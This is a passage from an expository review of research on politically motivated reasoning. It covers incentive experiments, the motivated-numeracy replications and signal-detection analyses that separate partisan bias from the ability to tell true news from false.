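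One remedy is to measure people's prior beliefs and adjust for them, as Stagnaro and colleagues did when studying numeracy. This helps, but a single survey question measures a belief only roughly, and the part it misses can still be mistaken for motive. The adjustment can also remove too much. If a man believes that guns make homes safer because he has spent years wanting to believe it, adjusting for that belief hides part of the effect of his wanting it to be true.

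In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) think the evidence fits two explanations for the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change equally well. One, a prominent explanation, is that people reject information that contradicts what they already believe. The other is that people are trying to be accurate but differ in what they consider credible evidence. A Republican who distrusts climate scientists might discount their reports for either reason.

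Someone who rejects a claim may want the truth but distrust the messenger, or he may not want the conclusion to be true. The difference would matter to anyone trying to persuade him. A messenger he trusts should help in the first case, but in the second he may start to doubt the new messenger too. The two explanations also overlap. In Kahan's experiment on scientific consensus, people were more willing to count a scientist as an expert when they agreed with the scientist's position, so an apparent difference in trust may itself be motivated.

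Ditto and colleagues call the underlying problem an "empirical catch-22." To change what people want to believe, an experimenter nearly always has to tell them something, and that information could itself affect their judgment, regardless of what they want to believe.

### Experiments that try to isolate the motive

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, kept prior beliefs from favoring either answer. He asked people for the median of their beliefs about some quantity, such as a crime rate, which is the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the truth was higher or lower than their median, and they judged how likely the source was to be truthful.

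Suppose the source either always tells the truth or always lies. The person believes that a truthful source and a lying one were each 50% likely to say "higher," so the message gives her no evidence about which kind she has, however strong her political views are. If she trusts the source more when its message favors her party, her prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. This is better evidence of motive than unequal ratings of a study, because the design removes the most obvious innocent explanation, which is reasonable reliance on prior beliefs. But the design depends on people giving their true median. If somebody states a number but privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the truth is higher, she should be 60% confident in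 a source that says "higher." A careless first answer could then look like a bias of ten percentage points.

Another approach is to pay people for correct answers, which changes their motivation without changing what they know. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues paid Americans to judge correctly whether political headlines were true. Across four experiments with 3,364 participants, payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that favored the other party.

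If partisans disagreed only because they had different information, paying them a dollar or two for correct answers should have made little difference. But the payments don't show what people believed when they weren't paid. Some may have known the answer all along and preferred to cheer for their side, which differs from reasoning their way to a false belief. Others may have given the answer they thought the researchers would mark as correct. The bias that remained under payment is also ambiguous, because it could come from honest differences in belief or from loyalties that mattered more to people than the money.

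Kim's 2025 experiment pushed the motive in the other direction by stirring up hostility between the parties. Unbiased updating from prior beliefs could explain why participants changed their opinions in the neutral setting, but not in the hostile one.

### Whether left and right are equally biased

Partisans on each side think the other side is the biased one. When Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a research website, Democrats thought "biased" described the average Republican much better than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the opposite.

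Their meta-analysis found nearly equal bias in both groups, with an average correlation of about 0.25. The difference between the groups, calculated within each experiment and then averaged, was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038). The correlation was similar whether experimenters changed the content of the information (0.236) or only its source (0.251).

Effects in individual experiments varied widely around these averages, from almost nothing to 0.696. The two largest came from the two best-known demonstrations, Cohen's first welfare experiment and the 1979 death-penalty study, which therefore exaggerate the usual size of the effect. The average was 0.266 in published studies and 0.139 in unpublished ones, though a standard statistical test showed no sign of publication bias. One side was sometimes more biased than the other. In one experiment on health care, the correlation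 was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals, while in another, on several social policies, liberals showed a strong bias (0.536) and conservatives showed no bias in their own favor.

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, reject the conclusion that left and right are equally biased. They argue that researchers chose the issues and materials in these experiments for other purposes, and partly to avoid differences between the two sides. If an experimenter looks for topics on which both sides will react strongly, the average bias across those topics is likely to be similar for each side.

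Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, reply that the experiments covered 16 subjects, from abortion and immigration to tax policy and medical marijuana. They see an advantage in the fact that most of the researchers weren't comparing liberals with conservatives and so had no reason to skew the comparison. They also point out that Democrats and Republicans might like their own parties equally well without being equally biased. Democrats might judge a policy by its contents, for example, while Republicans followed their party's endorsement. The experiments could have detected such a difference, but on average they found none.

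This answers the objection that the method guaranteed similar results for the two ideologies, but it doesn't make the topics representative. Ditto and colleagues doubt that anyone could define the full population of political issues, let alone sample from it. Their result is therefore better evidence for similarity on the issues researchers have studied than for any general claim about the two ideologies.

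Baron and Jost's other main objection is that the experiments don't measure bias, because it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs." Ditto and colleagues answer that prior beliefs should affect what a person concludes, but that the quality of the evidence should be judged by its own standards. They cite studies that equated prior beliefs across conditions and still found motivated reasoning, and others in which emotional reactions accounted for people's harsher judgments of unwelcome information.

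Ditto and colleagues also compare their experiments with research on prejudice. If readers give the same essay a lower grade when they think a woman wrote it, most psychologists call that bias, and few would accept low expectations of women as a defense. Ditto and colleagues surveyed 401 people online and report that laypeople mostly regard results like theirs as bias too.

The judge who was 80% sure shows why the standards argument is too strong. Her ratings differed by 15 points, but she made no error, because a surprising result was evidence that something had gone wrong with the study. The survey doesn't help much either, since most people's intuitions about what counts as bias could be mistaken. But Baron and Jost's defense gets weaker as the evidence is described more fully, because a prior belief then justifies less of the difference in ratings. The comparison with prejudice is also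 most persuasive when the description is full, since a teacher who has the whole essay has little need to guess its quality from the student's name.

Baron and Jost also accuse social psychologists of favoring a story in which both sides are equally at fault. Ditto and colleagues reply that social psychologists, who are mostly liberal, have at least as much reason to worry about overlooking bias on the left.

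Even if liberals and conservatives marked down unwelcome studies by exactly the same amount, one group could still be reasoning better about a given issue. One group's confidence might come from a large body of good research and the other's from rumor, and only the first group would have a good reason for its ratings.

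## Whether knowledge and numeracy make partisan bias worse

People with better reasoning skills should disagree less along party lines if political evidence is misread for lack of skill. But better skills might increase partisan disagreement if people misread evidence to defend a position, because a good reasoner can find reasons to reject an unwelcome result that a poor one would miss. Taber and Lodge found suggestive evidence of this, as the participants who knew most about politics were among those whose attitudes became more extreme.

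What Kahan and colleagues call the science comprehension thesis holds that most people know little science and rely on quick, emotional judgments that slower thinking would correct. Its supporters usually recommend better science teaching or leaving decisions about risk to expert regulators. Kahan's own thesis is that people protect their standing in a group, and it predicts that the best reasoners will be the most divided. If he is right, teaching everyone statistics would not end the dispute over gun control and might deepen it.

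### Knowledge and division over climate change

Early surveys fit Kahan's prediction. In 2012 he and several coauthors reported that the Americans who understood science best were the most polarized over climate change. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people with more education and science literacy held more polarized beliefs on controversial scientific topics.

We can't tell from these surveys whether skill causes the division. People who follow science probably follow politics too, so they are more likely to know what their party thinks about the climate. They may also have spent years reading different newspapers, and careful readers of different newspapers can end up disagreeing more than people who read nothing.

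Random answers from people who don't understand the question could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans believe some claim about the climate, whatever their knowledge of science. Among people who understand the question, the gap is 50 points. If 40% of the less knowledgeable don't understand it and answer at random, the survey results for that group will be 68% and 38%, a gap of 30 points. The knowledgeable would look more polarized even if nobody had used their knowledge to defend their beliefs.

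An experiment can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same evidence and asking a question with a correct answer.

### A table that misleads at first glance

Kahan and colleagues gave participants a small table of numbers. One version compared cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not, and showed how many in each group saw crime rise or fall the next year. Participants saw only the four counts. The last column shows the result of the arithmetic they needed to do themselves.

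| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether cities with the ban were more likely to see crime fall, or more likely to see it rise, than cities without it. The correct answer was that they were more likely to see it fall. Crime rose in 223 cities with the ban and fell in 75, but it rose in a larger share of the cities without the ban. Comparing only 223 with 75 makes the ban look like a failure because it leaves out the cities without one. Comparing 223 with the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose is also misleading, because more than twice as many cities had the ban.

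Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Swapping the headings "rose" and "fell" reversed the correct answer. Two further versions used the same numbers for a nonpolitical topic, patients who had or hadn't used a new cream for skin rashes.

Each of 1,111 American adults saw one of the four versions. They also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason correctly with numbers, and scored 3.7 on average. Overall, 59% misinterpreted the table, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

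Numeracy helped people a lot in reading the skin cream table. Among those who answered at least seven of the nine test questions correctly, 75% read it correctly, compared with only 57% when the table was about guns.

The partisan gap is the difference in accuracy between people whose politics fit the correct answer and people whose politics conflicted with it. Kahan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the responses and estimated a gap on the gun tables of 45 percentage points (±14) among people with seven correct answers on the numeracy test and 25 points (±10) among people with three. The 20-point difference (±16) between those gaps is the evidence that numeracy makes partisan bias worse. The skin cream tables produced no meaningful partisan gap at either level of numeracy.

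The model also shows where the extra 20 points came from. This table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of a person with seven correct answers over a person with the same politics and three:

| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer contradicts their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |

More numerate people did better by about 27 points on average when the correct answer was welcome and by about 7 when it wasn't. Kahan and colleagues attribute this gap to when people stop thinking. A liberal who glances at the table above sees what looks like a failed ban. She doesn't like that answer, so she keeps working, and if she is good with numbers she finds the correct one. With the headings swapped, the ban seems at first glance to have worked, and she stops there. Dawson, one of the coauthors,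 had similarly found in earlier work that people solved the card puzzle more often when they wanted the rule to be false.

Less numerate partisans did much worse than more numerate ones when their party's answer was correct. The two groups would have done equally well if everyone had simply chosen their party's answer without reading the table. Some people may still have answered this way.

The estimate of 20 points is imprecise, with a margin of error that extends from 4 to 36 points. If the true difference were 10 points, an experiment with this margin would detect it only about one time in four. The estimate would then be too high, because only estimates above 16 points would be significant.

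In a result that Kahan and colleagues had not predicted, a person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points (±12) more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed that it reduced it. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the table, apart from any party loyalty.

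### The replications and Kahan's reply

Psychologists call the larger partisan gap among numerate people "motivated numeracy", but some also use the term for the gap itself. The definition affects which studies count as successful replications. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, reported reproducing the effect, although the gap in their data was no larger among more numerate people. They also listed four earlier replications as successes, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 participants. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used the stricter definition and counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success was an Australian experiment about climate change.

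Kahan and Peters responded to the failed replications in a 2017 paper, describing rumors of nonreplication as "greatly exaggerated". According to Stagnaro and colleagues, they argued that a fair test needs a large sample that matches the American public, and that the failures may have resulted from using small samples of whoever was easiest to recruit.

The objection is a good one for some of these studies. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found no motivated numeracy, but it had only 55 participants, according to Connor and colleagues. Connor and colleagues planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford only 746, most of them British. Their table was about whether a stricter border policy reduces radicalization among immigrants. By their own calculation, they had enough people to detect an effect of numeracy on the partisan gap only if it explained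 at least about 0.8% of the variation in answers. The partisan gap itself explained about half that much, so they could have missed an effect as large as the gap. Participants also averaged 5.4 correct answers out of seven on the numeracy test, which left little room to distinguish good reasoners from very good ones.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) also found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of ideology. Persson and colleagues tested 3,000 people, nearly three times as many as the original study, so a small sample is a less plausible explanation for this result. Stagnaro and colleagues classify the result as mixed.

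Stagnaro and colleagues then designed an experiment to meet Kahan's conditions. They recruited 2,355 Americans from AmeriSpeak, a panel that selects its members at random from the national population. Before starting, they confirmed with one of the original researchers that this sample would satisfy the earlier criticism. Each participant read a table about one of five policies, on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Every table used the same numbers as the original study.

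People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also more accurate, by about the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. The estimated effect of numeracy on the partisan gap was practically zero (0.002, p = 0.94).

How much this rules out depends on the margin of error, but the paper has some misprints in its intervals. It gives an interval of 0.035 to 0.077 for the effect of numeracy on accuracy, which doesn't contain the estimate of 0.111. For the change in the partisan gap, it gives −0.04 to 0.0043, but the upper limit was probably meant to be 0.043, which would put the estimate in the middle. If that is right, and the figures are for one standard deviation of numeracy, as their size suggests, the experiment rules out an increase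 in the gap of more than about 4 points. On the same scale, the original increase would be about 10 points.

On gun control, the topic of the original study, the pattern was reversed. The partisan gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.089). Only on taxation did the result resemble the original, and it wasn't significant there either (p = 0.069). With five topics tested, one or two results like these are unsurprising.

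This is the best test so far of whether numeracy widens the partisan gap on these tables, and it suggests the original result was an overestimate or a fluke.

### Expectations or party loyalty

Even the original pattern may not have involved party loyalty. Numerate people might rely more on their prior beliefs about guns, which happen to differ by party. To check this, Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they believed about the policy. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the data agreed with their prior beliefs, but accounting for these beliefs reduced the gap due to politics only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Numeracy did not change the effect of prior beliefs either.

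Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found otherwise. Among 1,000 American adults from Mechanical Turk who were given the gun and skin cream problems, numeracy did not significantly increase the effect of political identity. But higher numeracy went with better answers only when the data agreed with people's beliefs about gun control and crime. Political outlook was only weakly related to those beliefs in this sample (a correlation of 0.24), which could explain why party and belief gave different results.

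Numeracy made the same kind of difference with the skin cream. Nobody's standing among friends depends on their opinion of an imaginary cream, so protecting one's group can't explain the difference there. Overall, though, only 37% of people read the skin cream data correctly when the data agreed with what they already believed, compared with 61% when the data contradicted it. We would expect the opposite if people were simply answering from their beliefs.

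Yu and Opfer's link between numeracy and prior beliefs is less secure than the null result of Stagnaro and colleagues, who looked for the same effect in a larger and more representative sample. Yu and Opfer found the link in an analysis they had not planned, and the more numerate participants unexpectedly did worse in two of the four versions of their arithmetic test.

Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found strong signs that people's expectations biased how they read data, but no signs that their party did. In October 2020 they showed 1,500 Americans tables about lockdowns, face masks, a vaccine or the drug hydroxychloroquine, which President Trump had promoted. Democrats and Republicans were equally accurate on all of these topics. Another table, meant to be neutral, compared how often COVID-19 and flu patients had a dry cough. When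 the data showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of people answered correctly, but when the data showed the reverse, 91% answered incorrectly. Most of them apparently reported what they had already heard about the disease.

Maguire and colleagues also found no motivated numeracy, but this part of their study is weak evidence because scores on their numeracy test did not predict who read the tables correctly. The test may not have measured the relevant skill.

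Answering from expectation is sometimes reasonable. If the judge who was 80% sure of her view didn't want to do the arithmetic, guessing that a study supported it would usually be more accurate than tossing a coin. That advantage disappears here because the experimenters decide at random which answer is correct. Answering from expectation is also a mistake because they are asking what the table shows, not what is true of the world.

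### Making the right answer easier to see

If people fall back on their beliefs because the arithmetic is tedious, doing some of it for them should reduce the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this in two experiments with about 1,000 British residents each. In the political problem, participants used a table to judge whether German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. They answered first without help, then saw the same problem again with help.

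In the first experiment, the help was a worked explanation below the table. It showed, for example, that support for extremism had risen in 181 of 242 towns, or 75%. In the second, the researchers put the percentages in the table itself, next to the counts. Both groups received the same kind of information, but the first group had to read a paragraph to find it.

The main analysis compared people with low and high scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers authoritarian, conservative and traditional attitudes. The researchers expected high scorers to welcome evidence that prayer rooms increase extremism and low scorers to welcome the opposite. These are the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between people who saw welcome and unwelcome data:

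| Help given | Scorers | Gap without help | Gap with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanation | Low | 18 | 14 |
| Worked explanation | High | 23 | 9 |
| Percentages in the table | Low | 19 | 13 |
| Percentages in the table | High | 33 | 2 |

The figures for the worked explanation with help are calculated from the averages that Gustafsson and colleagues report for both attempts combined. The researchers conclude that the percentages reduced the bias substantially, while the explanation reduced it only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Accuracy on all the problems, political and neutral, rose from 53% to 63% with the explanation and from 51% to 72% with the percentages.

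The contrast between the two kinds of help is less certain than this suggests. Averaged over low and high scorers, the gap fell by about 9 points with the explanation and 18 with the percentages. Each gap compares two groups of roughly 40 people, so it could easily be off by 20 points. The two kinds of help were also tested in separate experiments. Neither experiment had a group that saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

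Other attempts to simplify the data have had mixed results. In a 2020 study described by Gustafsson and colleagues, Baker and others used easier numbers. One easy table had 20 and 10 in the first row and 15 and 15 in the second, so even the usual shortcuts gave the correct answer. People made fewer mistakes, but the partisan gap shrank only slightly, and it was no larger among the more numerate. Yu and Opfer drew the counts as shaded sections of a line to make the proportions visible. This raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, but it helped no more with data about guns than with data about skin cream.

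A partisan gap that persists on very easy tables is hard to explain by difficulty with arithmetic. Some people may be using the question to express their beliefs about guns, as voters in the Roy Moore poll seem to have used theirs to show which candidate they supported. Percentages might reduce this by making a wrong answer feel more obviously wrong, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

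Ballarini and Sloman tried a different kind of help, making people consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. More numerate people were then more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. The result is tentative because the study had so few participants, but asking people to consider the opposite has had similar success.

### What a null result leaves of the identity-protective thesis

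In the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, the partisan gap stayed about the same as numeracy rose. This result fit neither the science comprehension thesis, which implied that the gap would shrink, nor Kahan's thesis, which implied that it would grow.

Kahan's thesis could still be true. He and his colleagues point out that even people with modest skills can work out what their friends believe and believe it too, so protecting one's place in a group may not require skill with statistics. But they also argued that if it is in people's interest to reason this way, the best reasoners should do it most, and they presented their experiment as support for that inference. Without a larger gap among the numerate, the experiment no longer supports their explanation over its rivals. The gap of about 8 points that remained after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for prior beliefs is consistent with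 group loyalty, but also with differences in what partisans have read and whom they trust, which a question about one belief would not fully measure.

The null result also makes it less likely that scientifically literate people divide over climate change because of a special skill at misreading data, and more plausible that they divide because of differences in information and political awareness. Still, reading a four-number table takes a minute or so and may not engage the skills people use in years of arguing about the climate. Kahan reported in 2013 that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it, credited non-numerical evidence more selectively. Replications of the table problem don't directly test that finding.

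The newer results are more encouraging for teachers than the original. In the data of Stagnaro and colleagues, people one standard deviation higher in numeracy, if that is the unit they used, were about 11 points more accurate, while accuracy fell by 9 points when the answer was unwelcome. A person that much more numerate than average would therefore read an unwelcome table about as well as the average person reads a welcome one.

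## Telling true from false versus favouring one's own side

Stagnaro and colleagues found that numerate people read the study's tables more accurately but favored their own side just as much as everyone else. A person can evidently be good at finding the right answer and still be partisan, so researchers need to measure accuracy and partisanship separately. For judgments of news, they use two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how well people pick out a faint signal from background noise.

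### Hits, false alarms and two scores

Suppose a judge reads a mix of true and false claims and accepts or rejects each one. Her hit rate is the share of true claims she accepts, and her false-alarm rate is the share of false claims she accepts. A high hit rate is little evidence on its own that she can tell true claims from false ones, since she could get one by accepting everything.

The theory assumes that each claim seems more or less plausible to her. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some true claims sound absurd and some false ones sound sensible. She sets a cutoff and accepts every claim that seems more plausible than that. Two formulas then separate how well she tells the claims apart from how readily she accepts them:

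discernment: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a distance on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If she accepts 84% of true claims, her cutoff is one standard deviation below the plausibility of the average true claim, so z(84%) is about 1. If she accepts 50%, her cutoff is at that average, so z(50%) is 0. Likewise, z(16%) is about −1.

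Discernment is therefore the distance between the average true claim and the average false one, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The threshold is the position of a person's cutoff for accepting a claim, relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if she accepts claims readily and positive if she is hard to convince.

Here are the scores of a judge who treats congenial and uncongenial claims differently:

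| Claims | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Discernment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80% | 40% | 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.10 | −½ × (0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29 |
| Uncongenial | 60% | 20% | 0.253 − (−0.842) = 1.10 | −½ × (0.253 − 0.842) = +0.29 |

This judge is strongly partisan, but she tells true from false equally well on both sides. Her threshold for accepting claims that favor her own side is 0.59 lower than her threshold for claims that favor the other side, and this difference is her partisan acceptance bias. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) call this myside bias in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* and treat it as a third influence on what people believe, alongside discernment and their overall threshold.

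If half the claims are true, the bias hardly affects how often she is right. She judges 70% of the claims correctly, and with a threshold of 0 for both sides she would get 71%. Raising her discernment to 1.6 as well would bring that to 79%. But with equal numbers of claims from each side, two thirds of the false claims she believes favor her own side, and two thirds of the true claims she rejects favor the other. A judge with the same skill and the opposite politics would make as many mistakes but end up with very different beliefs.

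### Scoring only the false claims

A researcher who counts only how many false claims people believe can mistake blanket skepticism for better judgment. Suppose a course on spotting misinformation makes the judge treat congenial claims the way she already treats uncongenial ones. She now believes 20% of the false congenial claims instead of 40%, which looks like a success. But she also accepts only 60% of the true ones instead of 80%, so her discernment hasn't changed.

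Outside the laboratory, the course might even leave her worse off, because most of the news people see is true. If she judged 100 claims that favour her side, 95 of them true, she would make 21 mistakes before the course and 39 after it.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, cite a reanalysis of training that seemed to make people better at spotting misinformation but had only made them more likely to call any news false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, warn that some media literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games may reduce belief in false news while increasing distrust of true news. They advise researchers to test every such program on both true and false news.

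*A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, describes the same problem in research on eyewitnesses. Witnesses who see the people in a police lineup one at a time pick out innocent people less often than witnesses who see them all together. Some researchers concluded that the one-at-a-time method was better. Signal detection analyses suggest that it makes witnesses more cautious without making them better at recognizing the culprit, and that it may make them slightly worse.

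### Lack of reflection or partisan bias

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked whether careful thinking protects people from partisan fake news or helps them to believe it. In two studies with a total of 3,446 participants, people rated the accuracy of real and fake headlines, some favorable to Democrats and some to Republicans. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5 cents.

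Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on reflection rated fake headlines as less accurate and were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. The link between reflection and disbelief in fake news did not depend on whether a headline suited the person's politics. These results contradict the prediction from Kahan's thesis that the most reflective people should be the most willing to believe fake news that suits them. Pennycook and Rand concluded that lazy thinking explains belief in fake news better than partisan bias does.

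This is good evidence against a partisan bias that grows with reflection. But people could also favor their own side to the same extent at every level of reflection, and the comparison would not reveal it. Batailler and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the data, calculating a discernment score and a threshold for each person's congenial and uncongenial headlines. These are their results for the two studies combined:

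| Influence | Effect | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| More reflective person | Better discernment | 2.6% |
| More reflective person | Higher threshold for all headlines | 0.4% |
| Congenial headline | Better discernment | 1.0% |
| Congenial headline | Lower threshold | 4.0% |
| More reflective person | No significant change in partisan acceptance bias | Under 0.1% |

These figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. Reflective people are better at telling real headlines from fake ones, and people of all kinds more readily accept headlines that favour their own side. Reflection neither increases nor reduces this partisan bias. By the usual standards, the effect of congenial headlines on the threshold is close to medium, and the other effects are at most small.

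*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment with similar results. People who had to decide quickly were worse at distinguishing true from false news, but their general tendency to call news false stayed the same, and the effect of their politics was largely unchanged. Because the experimenters imposed the time pressure, this is stronger evidence that thinking affects discernment than a correlation with test scores is.

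Pennycook and Rand kept their position. In a review of later research, *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), they pointed out that people are better at telling truth from falsehood when the news suits their politics, even though they believe more of it overall. They took this as evidence against the idea that politics makes people fall for fake news.

Gawronski, in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, replied that this was the wrong test. A partisan who accepts every congenial headline is right about the true ones and wrong about the false ones, so her bias need not affect her discernment. It appears in how much she believes overall. He argued that in Pennycook and Rand's pooled data from 14 studies and 15,442 people, politics had a larger effect on overall belief (about 0.70 in standardized units) than reflection had on discernment (about 0.45).

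In their reply, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), Pennycook and Rand noted that Gawronski had not disputed two of their main claims, that reflection predicts discernment whatever the politics of the news and that a difference between partisans need not come from motivated reasoning. They prefer to call the difference an effect of "political concordance", a term that describes it without implying a cause.

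Gawronski is right that comparing discernment can miss partisan bias. The judge in the worked example would show no bias on that comparison, although she believes twice as many false claims from her own side as from the other. His ranking of the two effects is less convincing, because one of his figures measures how much people believe claims and the other measures how well they tell true claims from false ones. A short test also measures reflection imperfectly, which makes the effect of reflection look smaller than it is.

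### What a low threshold says about motive

Pennycook and Rand are right that the difference doesn't establish a motive, and Gawronski agrees. A judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set her threshold by how many of the claims she expects to be true:

best threshold = ln(share false ÷ share true) ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a discernment of 1.10, the thresholds of −0.29 and +0.29 are exactly right for a judge who expects 58% of congenial claims and 42% of uncongenial ones to be true. Thinking that her own side is somewhat more truthful than the other is enough to lead her to these thresholds, even if she has no desire to favour it. The expectation is wrong in an experiment that uses equal numbers of true and false headlines on each side, but participants have no reason to know that.

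The formula also implies that people should rely more on expectations when they are bad at telling true claims from false ones, which makes some large biases more excusable than they look. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American partisans judge 80 political headlines as true or false, and 222 people, mostly British, judge statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

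| Average score | Political headlines | Vaccine statements |
|---|---|---|
| True ones accepted | 46% | 66% |
| False ones accepted | 28% | 24% |
| Discernment | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Overall threshold | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Partisan acceptance bias | 0.66 | 0.90 |

For a judge with average scores on politics, the bias would be about right if she expected 49% of congenial headlines and 41% of uncongenial ones to be true. On vaccines, she would have to expect roughly 59% and 33%. She would need only a mild opinion about which party is more honest to expect the 8-point gap on politics, but a much firmer view to expect the 26-point gap on vaccines.

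The threshold score also can't show whether a judge demands less of congenial claims or uses one cutoff throughout and finds congenial claims more plausible. Either would produce the same acceptance rates. Batailler and colleagues raise this ambiguity about familiar headlines, which people also accept more readily, whether or not they are true.

### The pooled evidence

In two recent meta-analyses, politics mainly affected how readily people accepted news. Sultan and colleagues analysed individual answers from 31 American experiments, a total of 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people. Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

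In Sultan and colleagues' data, people judged 68% of headlines correctly and had an average discernment of 1.19, close to that of the judge in the example. They had no overall tendency to call headlines true or false. They were clearly more inclined to call a headline true when it suited their politics (0.29, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). Whether a headline suited their politics had only a small effect on discernment, which may be zero (0.10, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.20).

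More reflective people had much better discernment (0.66, 0.52 to 0.81) and were somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. Unlike Batailler and colleagues, Sultan and colleagues also found that partisan bias was stronger in more reflective people. Thinking skill may therefore amplify partisan bias, although the best test of numeracy did not support this. Whether reflection does so remains unsettled, with one large analysis for it and one against. Even if it does, more reflective people are still better at telling true headlines from false ones.

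Pfänder and Altay worked mostly with average ratings and could not calculate d′ for every study, so they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. People rated true news well above false news (d = 1.12, 1.01 to 1.22) and were slightly better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32, 0.24 to 0.39). In the studies that supplied individual answers, about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news.

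Fourteen of the articles compared congenial with uncongenial political news. People were much more skeptical of uncongenial news, by 0.78 (0.62 to 0.94), but about equally good at telling true from false in both. The small difference in discernment (0.08, −0.01 to 0.17) favored uncongenial news, the opposite of what Batailler and colleagues had found.

Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of news they dislike, rather than gullible about news they like. If so, making people more open to the other side's true claims would help more than making them more suspicious of their own side's false ones. It is well established that people judge the two kinds of news differently, but whether the fault is gullibility or skepticism depends heavily on which headlines they read.

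### The choice of headlines

Nearly all these experiments took their false headlines from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Fact-checkers don't pick claims at random, and the claims they check may be unusually easy to doubt. Pfänder and Altay found three papers whose researchers had instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. The 10,170 American participants in these studies were less discerning than the average across all the experiments, and they tended to believe too much.

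That affects the conclusion about skepticism. On Pfänder and Altay's scale, where 0 means no leaning, people scored −0.20 for congenial news, not clearly different from 0, and 0.58 for uncongenial news. If more believable headlines lowered both scores by 0.40, they would become −0.60 and 0.18. The gap would stay the same, but people would look gullible about their own side's news and nearly unbiased about the other side's.

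The gap itself is less easily distorted, because each headline favours one party and goes against the other, as in the matched experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled.

Comparisons between the parties lack this protection. Suppose two thirds of the false claims in a list favor Republicans and two thirds of the true ones favor Democrats. A Democrat and a Republican both accept congenial and uncongenial claims at the rates in the worked example. On the whole list, the Democrat's discernment score is 1.25 and the Republican's is 0.86, though neither is more skilled. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* acknowledges that its larger set contained more false news favorable to Republicans, and it repeats the analyses with a balanced set.

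Small sets of headlines are also a problem because one odd headline can shift the results, as Batailler and colleagues note about the studies they reanalyzed. Hubeny and colleagues improved on this by using 80 headlines, 20 of each kind. In their study too, reflective people had better discernment, but their partisan bias was not significantly smaller.

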